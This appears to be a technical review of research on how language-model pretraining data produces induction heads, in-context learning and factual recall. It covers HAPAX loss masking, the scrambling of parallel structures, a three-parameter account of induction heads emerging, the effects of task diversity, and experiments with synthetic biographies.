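The researchers also checked whether the influential texts worked only because they contained many repeated pairs. They built a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples and with similar entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and subject matter. The influential texts still had a larger effect. But the researchers don't mention matching the two sets for reliability, which mattered more than frequency in the 60-model grid. The influential texts' advantage could still come from more reliable repetition, as in an XML file where the same tag always comes before the same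 code.

The researchers also computed influence scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The highest-scoring texts included looser patterns, such as lists of television episodes or monthly figures in which only one part changes from one entry to the next. The researchers did not retrain these models, so the causal evidence covers only models with up to 160 million parameters.

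### Removing the reward for copying

Adding or deleting documents changes many features of the training data at once. Şahin and colleagues wanted to suppress copying alone, but their first attempts failed. In one, they added a penalty for the attention pattern that the prefix-matching score measures. The score fell, but the model still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the token it needed from a neighbouring position. In another, they reset the weights of any head whose score exceeded 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

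Disrupting particular heads or attention patterns did not remove the pressure to copy. As long as copying lowered the loss, the model learned another way to do it, which supports the causal claim. The researchers then changed which predictions counted toward the loss.

Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text from the Pile, but training ignores its loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the passage, which is about a third of all tokens. If $U$ is the set of remaining positions, the loss is

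$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. Suppose a passage mentions Tim Rice and later contains "Tim" again. If "Rice" follows, the prediction doesn't count toward the loss. If any new word follows, the prediction counts, and a model that gave "Rice" a high probability is penalized. Because the word that followed earlier is never the right answer at the positions that count, the model is trained to avoid predicting it.

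The researchers trained models with a billion parameters and included a control that ignored the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the results were:

| Tokens ignored in training | Accuracy at repeating random sequences | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Tokens that complete a repeated pair | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Removing a random third of the training signal had almost no effect on copying, so HAPAX's effect came from the specific tokens it ignored. The random control ran for only 5,000 steps, but copying normally appears within that time. By the end of training, at 19,900 steps, the HAPAX model had recovered some of the ability, but its accuracy was still 66% below the normal model's.

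In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point. Only one did so in the HAPAX model, and it strengthened gradually, without the usual sudden rise. Six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest final scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the normal model.

This makes sense if the model was learning to avoid earlier followers, because a head has to find a token before suppressing it. It also means counting heads by attention alone would overstate how much copying the HAPAX model could do.

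### What happened to other lookups?

Şahin and colleagues also tested tasks in which the answer is in the prompt but the model has to choose it. This is as close as any of the four studies comes to testing in-context retrieval in general. Each prompt began with five worked examples:

| Task | Normal model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Find the person named in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
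| Answer a question about a passage | 14.5% | 5.4% |
| Pick the colour from three words | 63.4% | 60.2% |

The HAPAX model did worse on nearly all the tasks of this type where the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that the reward for completing repeated pairs supports more than word-for-word repetition. But the test doesn't show whether the model failed to find the answers or found them and didn't output them, because HAPAX training discourages a model from reproducing a phrase of two or more tokens even if it has located the right one. The colour task shows that at least some selection by meaning survived.

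The results were very different for abstractive tasks, in which the answer does not come from the input and the model has to supply it. A prompt might give "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", to which the answer is "Cairo". The researchers tested 34 such tasks, again with five examples each. They also ran a version that kept the right answer out of the examples, because a task with few possible answers may otherwise show it by chance:

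| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| General knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying texts and answering general questions (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
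| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model did about as well overall as the normal model in the standard version and better when the answer was kept out of the examples. But keeping the answer out puts a model that tends to copy at a disadvantage. If a task asks whether a review is positive or negative and the right answer is "positive", all five examples must be negative. The normal model's accuracy on judging sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7% in this version, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. The HAPAX model's overall lead in this version, 22.1% to 15.1%, therefore probably exaggerates its advantage at learning tasks from examples.

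The grammar and translation tasks are a fairer comparison, because they have many possible answers and excluding the right one hardly changed the scores. The HAPAX model was ahead on both. For example, it scored 78.2% on putting verbs into the past tense, while the normal model scored 55.3%. The translation results are weaker evidence because the scores were so low, but the HAPAX model did not need the usual amount of copying to learn some tasks from examples.

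A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that completed pairs similar to earlier ones. It averaged 10.9% on the 34 tasks in their standard form and 12.8% when the answer was kept out of the prompt. These models may have missed something useful that models can learn from similar pairs, but the stricter rule also removed more than half the training signal, and the researchers did not run a control that removed the same amount at random.

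The main results come from one random seed. Two more runs with different seeds, hardware and number format showed similar trends, as did a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters.

### Scrambling similar phrases

If a model can learn tasks from examples without much exact copying, some other feature of ordinary text may teach it to do so. Chen and colleagues, who had searched for parallel structures in 2024, tested whether these pairs of similarly built phrases were responsible. They replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. In the example with two mortality rates, this would replace the "2013" in "infant mortality in 2013" with a random token.

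Training new models from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers continued training four GPT-2 models that already had the ability. They compared training on clean text, on text with scrambled parallel structures, and on text with the same number of randomly chosen tokens scrambled. They tested the models on nine tasks, such as changing verb tenses, copying a phrase and recognising palindromes, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt. The table shows accuracy in percentage points above guessing. The clean score for the smallest model is calculated from the reported averages.

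| Parameters | Clean text | Random tokens scrambled | Parallel structures scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | About 22.5 | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

On average, scrambling parallel structures reduced in-context accuracy by 51% compared with clean text, while random scrambling reduced it by 2%. Both effects varied widely between models. Scrambling parallel structures reduced accuracy by about 77% in the smallest model, but by 37% and 38% in the two largest. Random scrambling hurt the smallest model but improved the two largest, so its effects nearly cancel out in the average. At every model size, accuracy was between 42% and 71% lower after scrambling parallel structures than after random scrambling.

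The models had lost the ability to work out the task from the prompt, rather than simply becoming worse at the tasks themselves. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the models from the two scrambled conditions performed almost equally well.

Exact repetition explains only part of the effect. When the researchers scrambled parallel structures but spared pairs of phrases that ended in the same two tokens, accuracy still fell by 38%. On the copying task it fell by 82%, even though the repeated phrases were intact. When they scrambled tokens outside parallel structures that were also easier to predict with distant text, accuracy fell by only 17.5%, so the damage did not come just from making earlier text less useful.

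These results fit well with the HAPAX experiment, which ignored tokens that completed exact pairs but left many looser parallels in place. The model could still do abstractive tasks. Chen and colleagues scrambled the looser parallels, and in-context accuracy fell even when exact pairs remained. Learning a task from examples therefore seems to depend on a broader set of patterns than repeating a phrase does.

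But the GPT-2 experiment tests whether a model can lose an ability, not how it acquires one. Putting random tokens after familiar patterns makes those patterns unreliable for prediction, so the model may stop using them regardless of why it started. The study also didn't examine attention heads, so it can't show whether the training damaged a retrieval circuit or changed something else.

### Do induction heads underlie in-context learning?

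Chen, Luo and Pan found that strengthening induction heads improved in-context learning and weakening them made it worse. They present this as causal evidence that the heads are a foundation of in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues conclude that the link between the two is weaker than researchers had thought, at least for abstractive tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the two groups measured in-context learning.

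Chen, Luo and Pan used a version of Olsson and colleagues' loss-based measure, comparing the loss on the 500th token of a Wikipedia text with the average loss on the first 50. They did not ask the models to learn tasks from examples.

Şahin and colleagues tracked the original version of the measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token with how well it predicts the 50th. The normal model's score improved suddenly during training. The HAPAX model's score got worse, even though that model did as well as the normal one on abstractive tasks. They then limited the measure to texts in which neither token completed a repeated pair. The sudden improvement disappeared, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two models.

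The loss-based measure therefore mostly measures copying. The influence experiment shows that texts that strengthen induction heads also help a model use earlier text to predict later tokens. But if most of that benefit comes from copying, the result is weak evidence that the heads help a model learn a new task. The models were also small, and Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that something else in the selected texts could have affected both the heads and the score.

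The HAPAX result shows that a model can learn abstractive tasks without the usual number of strong induction heads, but a normally trained model might still use the heads for those tasks because it has them. Chen, Luo and Pan cite a study by Crosbie and Shutova in which disabling induction heads in trained models made few-shot learning worse. Both findings can be right, because an ordinary model may rely on its induction heads even if it could have acquired the same ability with fewer strong ones.

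Şahin and colleagues also disabled heads in their own models. Function vector heads, which also formed under HAPAX, mattered more for abstractive tasks than the heads with high prefix-matching scores. But disabling just the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the normal model's accuracy to nearly zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually as they disabled more of these heads. The normal model evidently depended heavily on at least the first step of the induction circuit. This does not show that the model depended on the induction heads themselves, because previous-token heads have other uses, such as combining the pieces of a word.

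Yin and Steinhardt also suggested that some induction heads later turn into function vector heads. If every function vector head had to start as an induction head, induction heads could be necessary during training even if the finished model no longer used them. The HAPAX model developed function vector heads without the usual surge of induction heads, so that requirement is unlikely. Induction heads could still have played a smaller role, because the model had one head with a high prefix-matching score and could repeat some random sequences.

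## Why does next-word prediction lead to them, and does variety matter?

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, and a weight moves only if a slight change would improve the predictions. This explains how a model could strengthen an induction circuit it already has. The circuit's origin is harder to explain, because its two parts are in different layers. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) presume in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that neither part improves the predictions on its own.

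A model with a single layer can't easily avoid this problem. In the sequence "a b c a b", the last position could attend to the earlier b and retrieve the number 2 as its position, but it would need a second lookup to find the token at position 3. Alternatively, it could collect every token with its position and work out the answer afterwards, but its vector would then have to hold the whole text and grow in proportion to the text's length $n$. With two layers, a vector only needs to identify one token and one position, which takes a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. This explains the exponential gap between one layer and two, which Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in 2024.

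### A plateau and then a sudden drop

To study how the circuit forms, Singh and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on a task that requires copying. Each sequence contains two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model has to give that character's label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise which label belongs to which character.

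With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models first reached 50% accuracy, because they had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one. They stayed there for a while, then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. Induction heads formed at the same time.

To find out what caused the drop, the researchers held some of the network's internal activations fixed throughout training and watched how the rest developed. They identified three processes that each improved smoothly and may interact to produce the sudden change. Two of them, marking each token with the one before it and then finding the match, are expected from the usual account. The third was copying the label from the matching position to the output, which researchers had often assumed was easy to learn.

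The trained network had more induction heads than it needed. Accuracy was about 98% whether only the strongest head in the second layer was active or only the other heads were. Networks trained with a single active head in that layer all learned the task, but later. Extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning, which may help explain why large models have so many.

### A model with three parameters

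Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the process to equations. Their model reads $N$ pairs, each made up of an item and its label, and then has to give the label of an item that appears again at the end. Three numbers describe the circuit:

- $\alpha$ sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it. This is the previous-token head.
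- $\beta$ sets how strongly the final item attends to a label that carries the mark of a matching item. This is the induction head.
- $\gamma$ sets how strongly the model outputs what the induction head retrieves.

Let $a$ be the share of attention that the correct label pays to its own item in the first layer, and $p$ the share that the final item pays to the correct label in the second. To simplify the mathematics, the researchers assumed that the question is always about the last pair. This gives

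$$a=\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2},\qquad p=\frac{e^{\beta a}}{e^{\beta a}+2N-1}$$

The loss, lightly rewritten, is

$$\mathcal L=1-2\gamma p+\gamma^2\left(p^2+\frac{(1-p)^2}{2N-1}\right)$$

A model that outputs nothing has a loss of 1. The second term is the reduction in loss from retrieving the correct label, and the last is the penalty for an output that is too strong or includes other items and labels.

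The important feature is that $\beta$ and $a$ appear only as a product. With eight pairs, and with $\gamma$ at its best value in each case, the loss is as follows:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Attention to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.3% | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.3% | 0.938 |
| 0 | 5 | 8.5% | 0.885 |
| 5 | 5 | 86.5% | 0.002 |

A strong previous-token head is useless by itself, and a strong induction head helps only slightly. Together they almost solve the task.

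The induction head can help a little on its own because attention starts out evenly spread. Even an untrained first layer mixes a small amount of each item into the label after it, which gives the second layer a faint mark to match. This is how the circuit gets started. If training follows the slope of the loss continuously, the two attention parameters change at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=aK,\qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\beta\,a(1-a)K$$

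where $K$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the product $\beta a$ increases. All three parameters start at zero. At that point $K$ is also zero, because the model outputs nothing and it makes no difference where it attends. Only $\gamma$ can grow, at a rate of $1/N$.

As $\gamma$ grows, the model learns to output the average of everything in the list. This average includes the correct label, so the loss falls slightly, from 1 to 0.969 when there are 16 pairs. Now $K$ is positive and $\beta$ starts to grow, but only at a rate of about $1/(2N^2)$, because both the mark and the attention to it are weak. At first, $\alpha$ grows even more slowly, because its growth depends on $\beta$. But as $\alpha$ grows, the mark becomes clearer and $\beta$ grows faster, which makes $\alpha$ grow faster too.

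For long lists the equations simplify, as long as the first layer's attention is still spread widely. In that case $\alpha\approx\beta^2/2$, and the time it takes to reach a given $\beta$ is

$$t\approx 2N^2\int_0^{\beta}e^{-u^2/2}\,du$$

This integral has a finite limit however large $\beta$ becomes, so growth becomes explosive at $t\approx\sqrt{2\pi}\,N^2\approx 2.5N^2$. About two-thirds of the way to that time, $\beta$ has reached 1 and $\alpha$ has reached 0.5, but with 16 pairs the loss has only fallen from 0.969 to about 0.965. The circuit grows steadily during the plateau, with little visible effect on the loss.

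Muşat and colleagues proved that the parameters always emerge in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$ and that the total time grows with the square of $N$. When they trained the network without restricting it to these three parameters, only the same three grew large, and training them alone produced nearly the same loss curve. The network was still simplified, with no feed-forward layers and only one question per sequence.

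In ordinary text, unlike in this set-up, a previous-token head can be useful even without an induction head, because the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone. The first part of the circuit could form for that reason alone, which would shorten the plateau.

Length also has a different effect. In the three-parameter model, doubling the length of the list quadruples the time. But in models trained on English, doubling the length of each text reduces the number of updates needed by about 35%, according to a formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues. This is probably because a long stretch of real text contains many lookups, some of them over short distances, while the simplified task has one question at the end of the list. The three-parameter model explains the plateau and the sudden drop well, but its $N^2$ rule doesn't apply to ordinary pretraining.

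### What has to repeat

The circuit can form only if copying lowers the loss often enough. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial text to separate copying from general knowledge of which tokens go together. Most tokens in the text follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the previous token. The exceptions are the tokens that come after certain trigger tokens. Within one text, a trigger always has the same token after it, but that token can change from one text to the next.

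*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explains that a two-layer transformer learns to copy from text with the triggers, but induction heads do not emerge without them because the text has few consistent repeated patterns. Copying helps most with pairs that repeat within a text but differ between texts. For example, "Mrs" might come before "Patel" throughout one document and before "Dursley" throughout another. The paper's own example, the Harry Potter spell "Avada Kedavra", is weaker because a model could simply memorise that "Kedavra" follows "Avada". In *Birth of a Transformer*, a feed-forward layer can store the general probabilities while the induction head handles the pairs specific to each text.

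Repetition also affects how soon the circuit forms. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a simple model that has to find the one relevant token among $T$ and learn how to transform it into the answer. As in the three-parameter model, each part learns slowly until the other improves. If the tokens are vectors with $d$ entries and the relevant one appears $B$ times, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

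$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{B}$$

Attention is evenly spread at first, so a token that appears twice starts with twice as much of it. This strengthens the learning signal and halves the plateau.

The researchers then trained two-layer transformers to read a list of pairs and give the partner of one item, which requires an induction circuit. The time before learning began grew with the number of pairs raised to the power of 2.25, close to the square that Muşat and colleagues derived. Repeating the relevant pair within a list made learning up to four times as fast, and asking about a few items more often across the training data made it up to twice as fast. The researchers measured learning on lists without repetition, so the models had not just become better at repetitive data.

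Too much repetition had a drawback, however, because if the relevant pair appears several times in a list, a model can often find the answer by choosing the most frequent value, without matching anything. This shortcut fails when nothing repeats. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that low diversity helps attention patterns form sooner, but high diversity gives better results if training lasts long enough.

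### Learning to follow a chain

Induction heads can form from one kind of repeated pattern, but some lookups require several steps. Muşat studied chains of lookups in which each answer is the starting point for the next. Large language models followed chains of up to five equations almost perfectly when they had to answer without writing out the steps.

The number of layers this takes depends on how fast information can spread. Muşat assumed that one position can attend to another only if they already share some information, either because they hold the same token or belong to the same pair. When it attends, it receives everything the other position contains. The positions in a chain then form a line, and each initially shares information only with its neighbours.

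Each position starts with two pieces of information: its token and the location of its pair. In each layer, it can combine what it has with the information on either side, so the amount it holds can roughly triple. After $t$ layers it holds at most $3^t+1$ pieces. To connect the question to the answer across $D$ steps, the last position needs $2D+1$ pieces, which requires

$$3^t+1\ge 2D+1\quad\Rightarrow\quad t\ge\log_3(2D)$$

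| Layers | Most pieces a position can hold | Longest chain the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 28 | 13 |

A chain of five steps needs 11 pieces, slightly more than two layers can handle, so at least three layers are necessary. This bound can be too low. It allows a single layer for a one-step chain, but a one-step chain is the ordinary induction task, which takes two. The calculation counts information arriving from both directions along the line, although only one direction leads to the answer. It also ignores the limited size of the vectors and whether training would find the solution.

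To study training, Muşat gave small transformers four interleaved chains of random vectors. In one condition, a model had to output only the final answer of each chain. In the other, it also had to output every intermediate answer. Each condition had 64 models, eight for each depth from one layer to eight.

None of the models trained only on final answers, whatever their depth, learned to follow a chain of three steps. Their loss stayed above 0.7. A model that output the average of the four possible answers would have a loss of 0.75, so these models may have learned which vectors were possible answers but not which one belonged to which question. This would resemble the 50% plateau in the experiment with handwritten characters.

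The models that also trained on intermediate answers learned to follow chains, even though theirs had five steps. They always learned the steps in order, and the later steps needed more layers.

In a separate 24-layer model, Muşat recorded when each attention head began to work. The model made little progress for about 450 passes through the training data, until an induction circuit appeared and solved the first step. A head in the next layer soon used the circuit's output to solve the second step. One head in each of the next two layers then solved the third and fourth steps.

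Muşat infers that natural language teaches multi-step retrieval in a similar way, because it contains very diverse tasks of varying difficulty. The experiment supports the claim about difficulty. A model that can already do one lookup has much less left to learn before it can do two, just as the induction head in the three-parameter model learns faster once the earlier part of the circuit has formed. But all the steps were the same kind of lookup, so the result is not evidence that diversity helps.

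It is also uncertain whether the result carries over from random vectors to ordinary text. Muşat supplied all the intermediate answers for every chain, while a text provides only the next token. A program that prints a, then b and then c would come close to the experiment, but most texts don't spell out each step. The experiment also doesn't show that models can't learn from final answers alone, since it lasted 10,000 steps and plateaus in other experiments have lasted much longer. The models with intermediate answers had five targets per chain instead of one, so they may have benefited from the larger training signal as well as from the order of difficulty.

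### Does it help to mix different tasks?

One kind of lookup is evidently enough to produce ordinary induction heads, whereas the variety hypothesis is about mixing different kinds. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a single task with 50 characters and five labels, and it was also accurate on characters it had never seen. The characters didn't need to be very varied, because the model had to look up a new pairing in every sequence.

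For more complex mechanisms, the closest evidence comes from experiments on learning a task from examples in the prompt. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on one to six such tasks at once. The model is given pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, which changes with every sequence, and has to predict the next output. In linear regression, the rule is linear. In sparse parity, each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the output is the product of the entries at a few positions that stay the same within a sequence.

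The table gives the number of training steps before the loss on each task left its plateau, averaged over the different combinations of tasks:

| Tasks trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Sparse parity (two entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | More than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

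Every row used the same amount of data per step, so with six tasks each one received only a sixth of it. The model therefore learned linear regression from about 110 times fewer linear regression examples than when it trained on that task alone. The effect also appeared in Mamba and Hyena, so it doesn't depend on attention. Adding a task based on artificial languages shortened the other tasks' plateaus, but training alongside them did not shorten its own.

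Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks share a structure, and that this structure is the hard part to learn. When they trained a model on one task until it left the plateau and then switched to another, it learned the second task quickly. An induction head was an obvious candidate for the shared structure, so they ran the same test with a retrieval task that matches exactly what an induction head does. The model saw a list of keys and values and had to give the value for one of the keys.

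Training on retrieval first did not significantly shorten the plateaus of the other tasks. The results are strong evidence that variety can make learning easier, but the benefit did not come from induction heads. The test also measured whether retrieval helps a model learn other tasks, while the variety hypothesis is that varied tasks help a model learn retrieval.

The researchers tried one small set of language tasks, which may be closer to retrieval. A word-selection task had a long plateau. Mixing in what appears to be an easier version of the task shortened the plateau, and so did mixing in a task about word length. The first result could be another case of graded difficulty, but the second suggests that a different task can also help.

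Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved that a version of this speed-up occurs in a simplified model. They compared training on one broad family of linear rules with training on a mixture of two narrower, partly overlapping families that together covered the same range. With the mixture, the model first learned what the two families had in common, which accounted for most of the plateau, and then quickly learned the rest. Their model had only one attention layer, so it could not contain the usual kind of induction circuit. The proof therefore supports the explanation for regression but provides little evidence about retrieval.

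### Many examples of one kind of task

Variety can also mean more distinct tasks of a single kind. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and changed the number of different hidden rules it contained. Testing the variety hypothesis requires this kind of control, although the experiment did not involve lookups.

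With up to about 64 rules, the model identified the familiar rule that best fitted the prompt and did badly on new ones. With many more, it came close to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the examples and so works on new rules too. The turning point was between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, training on more data about the same rules made the model rely more on the rules it had memorised, whereas above it, the same kind of extra data made the model more general. Larger models needed more rules to reach this point, presumably because they could memorise more.

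The result favours variety in content rather than in kind. If the same applies to retrieval, a model trained only on text about the same few people and their favourite foods could memorise the pairs, while one trained on text about thousands of people would gain more from looking them up. This is compatible with the view that repetition produces induction heads, because the pairs can vary between texts and still repeat within each one.

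### Varied structure with repetition

Hahn and Goyal (2023) come closest to testing the effect of variety in the structure of text in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*. They argue that language reuses a limited set of operations, such as naming a country's capital, in many combinations. A prompt that lists countries with their capitals is easy to describe as one operation repeated, so a good predictor will predict that the pattern continues.

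They proved a limit on how many mistakes an ideal predictor makes as the list grows to $n$ examples:

$$\text{total mistakes}\le\mathcal O\big(R_n+D[\tau_\phi]\big)$$

Here $D[\tau_\phi]$ is the length of the shortest description of the task in terms of the operations in the training text. $R_n$ is the extra length needed to describe $n$ repetitions of an operation instead of one. If the training text often applies the same operation to one thing after another, $R_n$ stays small, and the predictor needs only a few examples. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit to the training text, so the researchers also trained real transformers.

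They created an artificial world of 30 objects and 10 functions, each of which maps one object to another, and generated four sets of training text with 500 million tokens each. One set contained only lists of objects and their values under a single function. Two came from random processes that moved between objects and functions. One of these used five fixed processes, and the other used a new process for each document. The last set came from short random programs that could loop over objects, introduce new objects related to earlier ones, and use "if" conditions.

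Models trained on the lists learned to apply a single function but learned none of the other tasks. Models trained on the five fixed processes showed no in-context learning, while those trained on a new process for each document could do some tasks that combined functions. Only the models trained on text from the programs performed above chance on every group of tasks. They could also combine two functions that had never appeared in the same program, with little loss of accuracy on most tasks.

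Most of these tasks do not test in-context retrieval. The functions were the same throughout training, so the prompt only had to indicate which one to use, and the model could recall the answer from its weights. The exception is a group of two-class sorting tasks whose labels changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to take the right label from the examples. Only the text from the programs led to above-chance results on these tasks, which suggests that varied structure can help a model use information from its prompt. However, the four sets also differed in what they repeated and how much, so the advantage may not come from variety alone.

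The models trained on this text also developed attention heads that attended to matching structure. One head in the top layer of a smaller model attended mainly to earlier tokens that the same line of the program had produced. When the researchers prevented the top layer's heads from attending to any other tokens, the model's predictions improved. Such a head could use the looser kind of pattern that Chen and colleagues call a parallel structure because, unlike an induction head, it doesn't need the same token to occur twice.

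Hahn and Goyal then removed one feature at a time from the programs and trained new models. Without loops, which apply the same operation to several objects, the models did not learn any tasks from examples. The same happened when the programs could not introduce related objects. The "if" conditions also made the documents more varied, but removing them had no noticeable effect.

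## Does pretraining also teach models to look up facts in their weights?

A base model must retrieve a fact stored in its weights during pretraining to complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Researchers can invent facts and control exactly how the training text presents them, so the effect of training text is easier to test for this kind of lookup than for in-context retrieval.

### How a model completes "The capital of Poland is"

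Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave an early account in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its internal states one place at a time. Restoring the state at the subject's last token usually brought the answer back. In the early layers, this worked only if the MLPs could respond to the restored state, which suggested that the MLPs supply facts about the subject.

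Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the rest of the process in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. Applied to Poland, their account has three steps:

1. At "Poland", the early MLPs add many facts about the country to the residual stream.
2. At the last word, "is", attention brings in the relation, "the capital of".
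3. In later layers, attention heads at "is" attend to "Poland" and extract the fact that the relation calls for.

To test the first step, the researchers converted the model's internal state at the subject's last token into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. Disabling ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while disabling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

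In the same study, blocking attention from the last position to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%. The rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so information about the relation reaches the last position first.

In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's output ranked the model's final answer first. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads were selecting a particular fact rather than just passing on the most prominent one.

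Later work has complicated this account. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that researchers can change a fact by editing layers other than those where it appears to be stored. The components involved in recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking early MLPs damaged recall in most GPT models and Llama 3.1-8B, but that early attention layers were central in Llama 3.2-3B and most Qwen models.

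### One biography or many

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested what training text must contain for a model to retrieve facts from its weights. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on everyone's biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked about the other half, whose details the models had seen only in the biographies.

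| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and sentence orders | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography of each person had memorised the text. It predicted the first token of each fact in a biography with more than 99% accuracy. More repetition didn't help models answer questions. Even a model with 682 million parameters, trained on every biography 1,350 times, failed the test.

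To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal states. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer nearly 100% of the time from the model's state at the word just before it, but only 2% of the time from earlier states. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the details that came before it, such as a particular birth date followed by a particular university. A question that gives only the name doesn't include those details. The model did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name.

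With five reworded and reordered biographies of each person, the classifiers could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. Reordering made the preceding sentences unreliable clues, so the model had to connect each fact to the name.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that varied text matters for lookup. But its text presented the same facts in different ways, while the variety hypothesis is about different kinds of lookup. The experiment also concerns facts in the weights, and the evidence that task variety helps in-context retrieval is much weaker.

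Putting questions into pretraining also helped. The training text had only one biography per person, mixed with questions about half of the people. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. But questions made up 80% of the entries in this text, a far larger share than in ordinary writing.

The models also applied what they learned from some people to others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though their biographies had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrities did not fix the low accuracy. Varied text therefore seems to help only if some of it resembles the text that contains the facts.

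*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in a simplified model, where fine-tuning doesn't have to revisit every fact but does have to cover enough of the sentence patterns through which the model learned them. Otherwise, the facts can remain in the weights without the model being able to retrieve them.

### Learning the lookup before the fact

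The celebrity experiment suggests that learning a fact and learning how to retrieve it can happen separately. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in two stages, starting from the pretrained model Pythia-410M. First, they taught different copies of the model different material. Then they taught all the copies the same new facts about fictional countries, always as statements such as "The capital of X is Y".

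They then prompted the models with "- Capital of X:", a form that had not appeared in either stage:

| First stage | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Statements about other capitals | 0.0% |
| The same capitals in five forms, including questions | 97.7% |
| Incorrect capitals in a "Capital of A: B" form | 63.9% |
| Currencies instead of capitals | 90.0% |

The copies in the first two rows both completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly, so they had learned the new facts equally well. The first stage changed how they could retrieve those facts. Even false information helped, because it still taught the model to respond to the form of the request.

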